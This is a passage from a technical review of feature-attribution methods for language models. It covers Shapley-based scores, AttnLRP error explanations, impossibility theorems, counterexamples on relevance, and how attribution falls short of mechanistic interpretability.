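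Xiao and colleagues report accuracy 11% to 23% higher than earlier methods on two benchmarks, Verifiability-Granular and QuoteSum. They also report a perfect score on a retrieval task and about 3.2% higher precision on Natural Questions. These are good results for finding supporting text, but the value function is a substitute for the language model. A source token can raise the value of a coalition only if it is identical to the word in the answer. "Password" and "Hagazin" could therefore never get a positive score for the answer "Yin", although the model needs them to identify the right sentence. Exact computation does not remove this limitation, because it comes from the value function.

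### Explaining errors on realistic benchmarks

The tests so far examine attributions of correct answers or of text with a particular tone. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, asked whether attributions can help explain mistakes. They collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, GAIA2 for long tasks that use tools, MATH, and EvalPlus for programming.

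For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on a correct path. They then used AttnLRP to attribute the wrong token's logit minus the alternative's to the input tokens. Input tokens with positive scores favor the wrong token, and those with negative scores favor the alternative. The same difference would work as a value function for Shapley values. By linearity, an input token's Shapley value for the difference is its value for the wrong token's logit minus its value for the alternative's.

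Only about 21% of the failures met all the requirements. On IFEval and GAIA2, the researchers excluded about two-thirds of the failures because they found no suitable alternative token. Many failures may therefore not be due to a single token.

The researchers inspected a heat map of the input for each remaining case. If it gave no clue, they examined an attribution graph, which traces the scores through the model's layers. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heat map alone explained most cases. On MATH, many cases remained unexplained even with the graph.

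In a detailed analysis of 57 cases that excluded GAIA2, heat maps explained 34, or 60%. If these cases are typical, heat maps explained about one in eight of all the failures. The first round of labeling gives a rough idea of how many cases neither method explained:

| Benchmark | Cases | Explained by heat map or graph | Explained by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| EvalPlus | 19 | 12 | 7 |
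| MATH | 16 | 5 | 11 |

Heat maps explained 34 cases and the total was 35, which suggests that the graphs added few explanations. But the first-round labels are unreliable. Two annotators agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. After discussing the categories, they agreed on 88% of a set of 34 EvalPlus cases.

The most common explanation was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant token. In one example, the prompt asks for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, and the smallest model writes a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The heat map shows that the word "commas" had almost no effect. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the same word clearly counts against writing a comma. Underweighting "commas" plausibly explains the mistake, but a score near zero can also come from effects that cancel out, like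 the Shapley value of "fails" in the three-word game. Rewording the instruction would be a stronger test.

The unexplained mathematical errors have a different cause. In one, the model must continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175 to the power of 20 after "1.4", and writes 0 instead of 1. The relevant numbers are all in the prompt, and the error probably occurs in the calculation. Neither a better baseline nor a more accurate estimate of the input scores would reveal it. Tan and colleagues suggest tracing the model's individual components.

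A removal test on 60 of the failures, drawn from all four benchmarks, gave much better results:

| Method | Tokens masked on average | Cases in which the model dropped the wrong token |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The comparison does not include randomly chosen tokens, and removing a token can change the output without explaining the model's error. For example, masking a number in a math problem can easily change the next digit, whatever caused the miscalculation. AttnLRP therefore passed the removal test in every case, including those from MATH, the benchmark on which its heat maps explained the least.

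## What can no attribution of this kind establish?

A better baseline or a larger sample could fix some of the failures in these tests, but other limits remain even when every score is exact. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some questions about a model's behavior, a user who relies on Shapley values may do no better than guessing.

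### Same scores, opposite behavior

Suppose a model takes a single number x. The input is 0 and the fixed baseline is 2, so by efficiency the score of x must be the output at 0 minus the output at 2. The table gives the outputs of three such models, and each model is linear between the listed points.

| Model | x = −1 | x = 0 (input) | x = 1 | x = 2 (baseline) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
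| B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Near the input, increasing x raises A's output, lowers B's and doesn't change C's, yet all three get a score of 0. If the outputs at x = 2 were −5 instead, all three scores would be 5.

The theorem covers any pair of behaviors that a user might want to distinguish within some distance of the input, such as rising and falling. It assumes that the attribution method satisfies completeness, also called efficiency, and a narrow form of linearity. This linearity requires that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

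The result also requires that the feature can vary continuously around the input, that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighborhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behavior near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the last condition.

As in the table, the proof fixes the two behaviors near the input, then adjusts each function farther away, where the baseline has weight, until both models get the same score. Any procedure that uses only the scores must then answer "rising" with the same probability t for both models, so it is right with probability t for the rising model and 1 − t for the falling one. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the answer were chosen by a coin toss.

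This proof needs only two hand-built models, so it doesn't show how often real scores mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues also study an average case, using models of the form a·xⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution. Take n = 2, an input of 1, and a baseline that is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The score is then 0.36a − 1 and the slope at the input is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues give a range of 25% to 50% for such models, but their proof works only if the baseline averages zero, a condition that the published statement omits.

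The theorem limits what a user can infer from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarize it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Shapley values satisfy both completeness and linearity.

### Which rules does the theorem cover?

With a fixed or random baseline, the Shapley and Owen values meet both premises. The Banzhaf value does not satisfy efficiency, so the theorem as stated does not cover it.

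Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that Shapley values can be the same for different models extends to Banzhaf, Owen, leave-one-out and interaction scores, although they do not state this. The models in the proof are sums of single-feature functions, so all their joint dividends are zero. Each feature's Shapley, Banzhaf, Owen and leave-one-out scores therefore equal its own dividend, and every interaction score is zero. If two of these models have the same Shapley values, they also have the same scores under all the other rules, and even the same full list of dividends.

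The problem therefore comes from the value function rather than from efficiency. The value function compares a feature's actual value only with the baseline, while the user is asking about values close to the actual one. Conditional value functions may behave differently when features are correlated, but Bilodeau and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Words don't vary continuously, but the same proof should work for discrete features with more than a few possible values. For a prompt, the closest question is what happens if another word replaces "never". If v compares "never" only with a mask token, no score computed from v can show how the model would handle "rarely" or "always".

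If the analyst builds v by deleting words, v does contain the effect of each deletion, but single-word scores can lose it. Suppose v is −1 for each of two words alone and 0 for both together. In a second game, v is 1 for each word alone and again 0 for both. All Shapley, Banzhaf and Owen values are zero in both games, yet deleting either word lowers the output by 1 in the first game and raises it by 1 in the second. An interaction index distinguishes the games because it gives the pair a score of 2 in the first and −2 in the second. Interaction indices can recover some information that single-word scores lose, but only if v contains it.

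### Experiments and a direct remedy

To see whether the same problem arises with trained models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether attribution methods could be used to predict whether raising a feature slightly would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output responds strongly to small changes in the feature. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

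The first test is unnecessarily strict on SHAP because it assumes a high score means that raising the feature will help. In a linear model with weight w, the score is w times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline average, so the score and w have opposite signs when the value is below average. A user who knows the baseline could correct for this. The same effect may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, since no value can fall below that. The image results are also weakened by a mismatch between the SHAP scores, which came from blocking out groups of pixels, and the questions, which concerned single pixels. The theorem doesn't depend on either test.

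Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. For example, to find out whether a feature matters near its current value, one can try random nearby values and see whether the output changes. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature, and somewhere within a distance of 0.05 it changes by at least 0.01. By their formula, n random trials detect this change with probability 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which is 92% for five trials. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, and detecting a change more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 trials for ten features.

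The gradient is enough to predict the effect of very small changes to the input, and it is provably reliable for this. Running the model once more with a particular word deleted gives the exact effect of deleting that word.

### Can an irrelevant input get the highest score?

Another objection is that Shapley values can conflict with logical relevance, as *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* showed. In the loan example, a fact was relevant if it belonged to some minimal set of facts that guaranteed the decision. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that for any number of features from four upward, there are classifiers for which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score.

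Their four-feature example can be retold as a filter that flags a message if it contains a link and exactly two of three keywords. A message with the link and all three keywords gets through. The three keywords together guarantee this result with or without the link, and no set of features that leaves out a keyword guarantees it. The keywords are therefore relevant and the link is irrelevant.

Let v be the chance that the filter flags the message when each unknown fact is equally likely to be true or false.

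| Keywords known | v, link unknown | v, link known | Added by the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value weights the four rows equally, so the link gets (3/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/4 = 0.17, while each keyword gets −0.12. The Banzhaf value does worse, giving the link 0.21 and each keyword −0.07. Leave-one-out gives the link 0 and each keyword −0.5. With this kind of v, leave-one-out always gives irrelevant inputs zero, because an input that can change the classification by itself is relevant, but it can also give relevant inputs zero, as it did with the redundant documents.

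The link changes v, as the low balance does in the loan example, so its score is correct. The score would still mislead someone who wants to know why this message got through.

It is less clear how common such cases are. Huang and Marques-Silva derive lower bounds on the number of affected classifiers, but these are very loose. For example, with five yes/no features, the bound is that a relevant feature scores zero in at least 14 of about 4.3 billion possible classifiers. Their earlier exhaustive search of classifiers with up to four features suggested that conflicts between scores and relevance are not rare.

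### Changing the value function

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep Shapley's rule and blame the value function. In one of their examples, a small decision tree has two yes/no features. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. For an input where both features are 1, the first feature alone guarantees the output, but its ordinary Shapley value is 0 and the second feature's is 0.25.

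They propose two replacements. In one, v(S) is the chance that the output stays the same when the features outside S vary. The other is the guarantee-based v from the loan example, which is 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. Here are the Shapley values for both examples:

| Value function | Tree, first feature | Tree, second feature | Filter, each keyword | Filter, link |
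|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0 | 0.25 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Chance of the same output | 0.5 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Same output guaranteed | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The version in the second row fixes the problem for the tree but not for the filter. When a classifier has only two possible outputs, the chance of the same output is either v or 1 − v, so the scores can change only in sign. Létoffé and colleagues tested this version on six small trees with more than two outputs. The SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, while the modified version never did.

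The third value function gives zero to irrelevant features and only to them, but it is harder to compute. For some restricted classes of classifier, fast algorithms exist for ordinary Shapley values, but computing the guarantee-based ones is NP-hard, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely to exist. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that this difficulty is unavoidable, because even deciding which features are relevant is NP-hard for very simple classifiers. Computing any score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features would also show which features are relevant, so it must be at least as hard.

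An all-or-nothing guarantee also discards information about coalitions that almost guarantee the output. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) instead counts how many counterexamples a coalition rules out. A counterexample here is an altered input that produces a different output and changes no more features than necessary. In the paper's three-feature example, fixing any two features guarantees the output, so the all-or-nothing version gives each feature 1/3. Of the seven counterexamples, one changes features 1 and 2, four change features 1 and 3, and two change features 2 and 3. Fixing a feature rules out every counterexample that changes it. The Shapley values for features 1, 2 and 3 are therefore proportional to 5, 3 and 6, and feature 3 now ranks first. The Banzhaf values are the same because each counterexample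 changes only two features.

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) present nuSHAP, a practical version for larger models that checks guarantees only against a sample of inputs. They compared its top five features with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings. The average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the tools is too strong for the iris data. Disagreement alone also does not show which tool is right.

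This approach would be hard to use on long prompts. If no other text in the sample shares the words in a coalition, nuSHAP finds no counterexample and counts the coalition as a guarantee. A true guarantee must instead hold for every possible replacement of the other words, and for almost any coalition short of the full prompt, some replacement would probably change the answer, such as an instruction to give a different one. If only the full prompt guarantees the answer, every word is relevant and all the scores are equal.

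### When retrained models disagree

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Collinear features are so strongly correlated that a model could use one in place of another. A faithful ranking matches the scores of each model it describes, a stable ranking stays the same when someone retrains the model, and a complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to efficiency.

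The earlier example of reference letters illustrates the proof. One model uses the pronoun and ignores the first name. Suppose a second training run produces a model that uses the name and ignores the pronoun. Both models fit the data equally well because the name and pronoun always match. For a letter about Mary, a faithful ranking puts "she" first for one model and "Mary" first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, so it must either be wrong about one of them or tie the two words.

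Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. To fix this, they average the SHAP scores of at least 25 separately trained models, which reduces the reversal rate to below 1% and gives interchangeable features nearly equal scores.

This matters to someone drawing conclusions about a dataset or a training method, or comparing explanations across successive versions of a model. It matters much less for explaining one fixed model, and Caraker and colleagues state that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values. Averaging across models can even make the explanation of a single model worse. In the letter example, with random-baseline scores, "she" and "Mary" would each get an average of 1/4, which describes neither model.

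### From inputs to mechanisms

All the rules in this family compute their scores from v alone. If two models produce the same output for every coalition, they get the same Shapley, Banzhaf and Owen values, interaction scores and dividends, however differently they work inside. Sarpong and Commey list a related property among the axioms for attribution, implementation invariance, which requires models that compute the same function to get the same scores. This property is desirable when the question is about inputs, which is why AttnLRP's dependence on the order of multiplication was a flaw, but it is a limitation for someone who wants to know how a model reaches its output.

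Three different models could all produce the eight values of the three-word game. The first combines "never" and "fails" into a positive phrase, then applies it to "impress". The second treats "fails to impress" as a unit and negates it. The third looks up the answer in a stored table. The Shapley interaction score of "never" and "fails" is 5 in all three cases, so it is not evidence that any part of the model represents the double negative. An Owen value computed with those two words as a group is no better evidence, because the analyst chose the group.

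Scores can still rule out some mechanisms. The dividend of 6 for the whole phrase means that the model can't be computing this output by adding a separate contribution from each word. But the interaction could arise in any layer or, if v is a probability, in the final conversion of logits into probabilities.

The scores are also limited as evidence about causes. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attributions describe associations, and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Deleting a word from a prompt is a real intervention on the model's input, so the result shows how the deletion affects the output, but not how anything works outside the model. If "fatigue" gets a high score in a model's diagnosis, the score is evidence about what the model responds to, not about what causes the disease.

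Mechanistic interpretability, which Sarpong and Commey exclude from their survey, studies a model's internal computations directly. Researchers can record the activity of its components, or change that activity and observe what happens to the output. Explaining the arithmetic error in the expansion of 1.0175 to the power of 20 requires this kind of work. Game-theoretic rules can help too if the players are attention heads or other components instead of words. A high score then means the output depends on a component, but researchers need further experiments to find out what that component computes.
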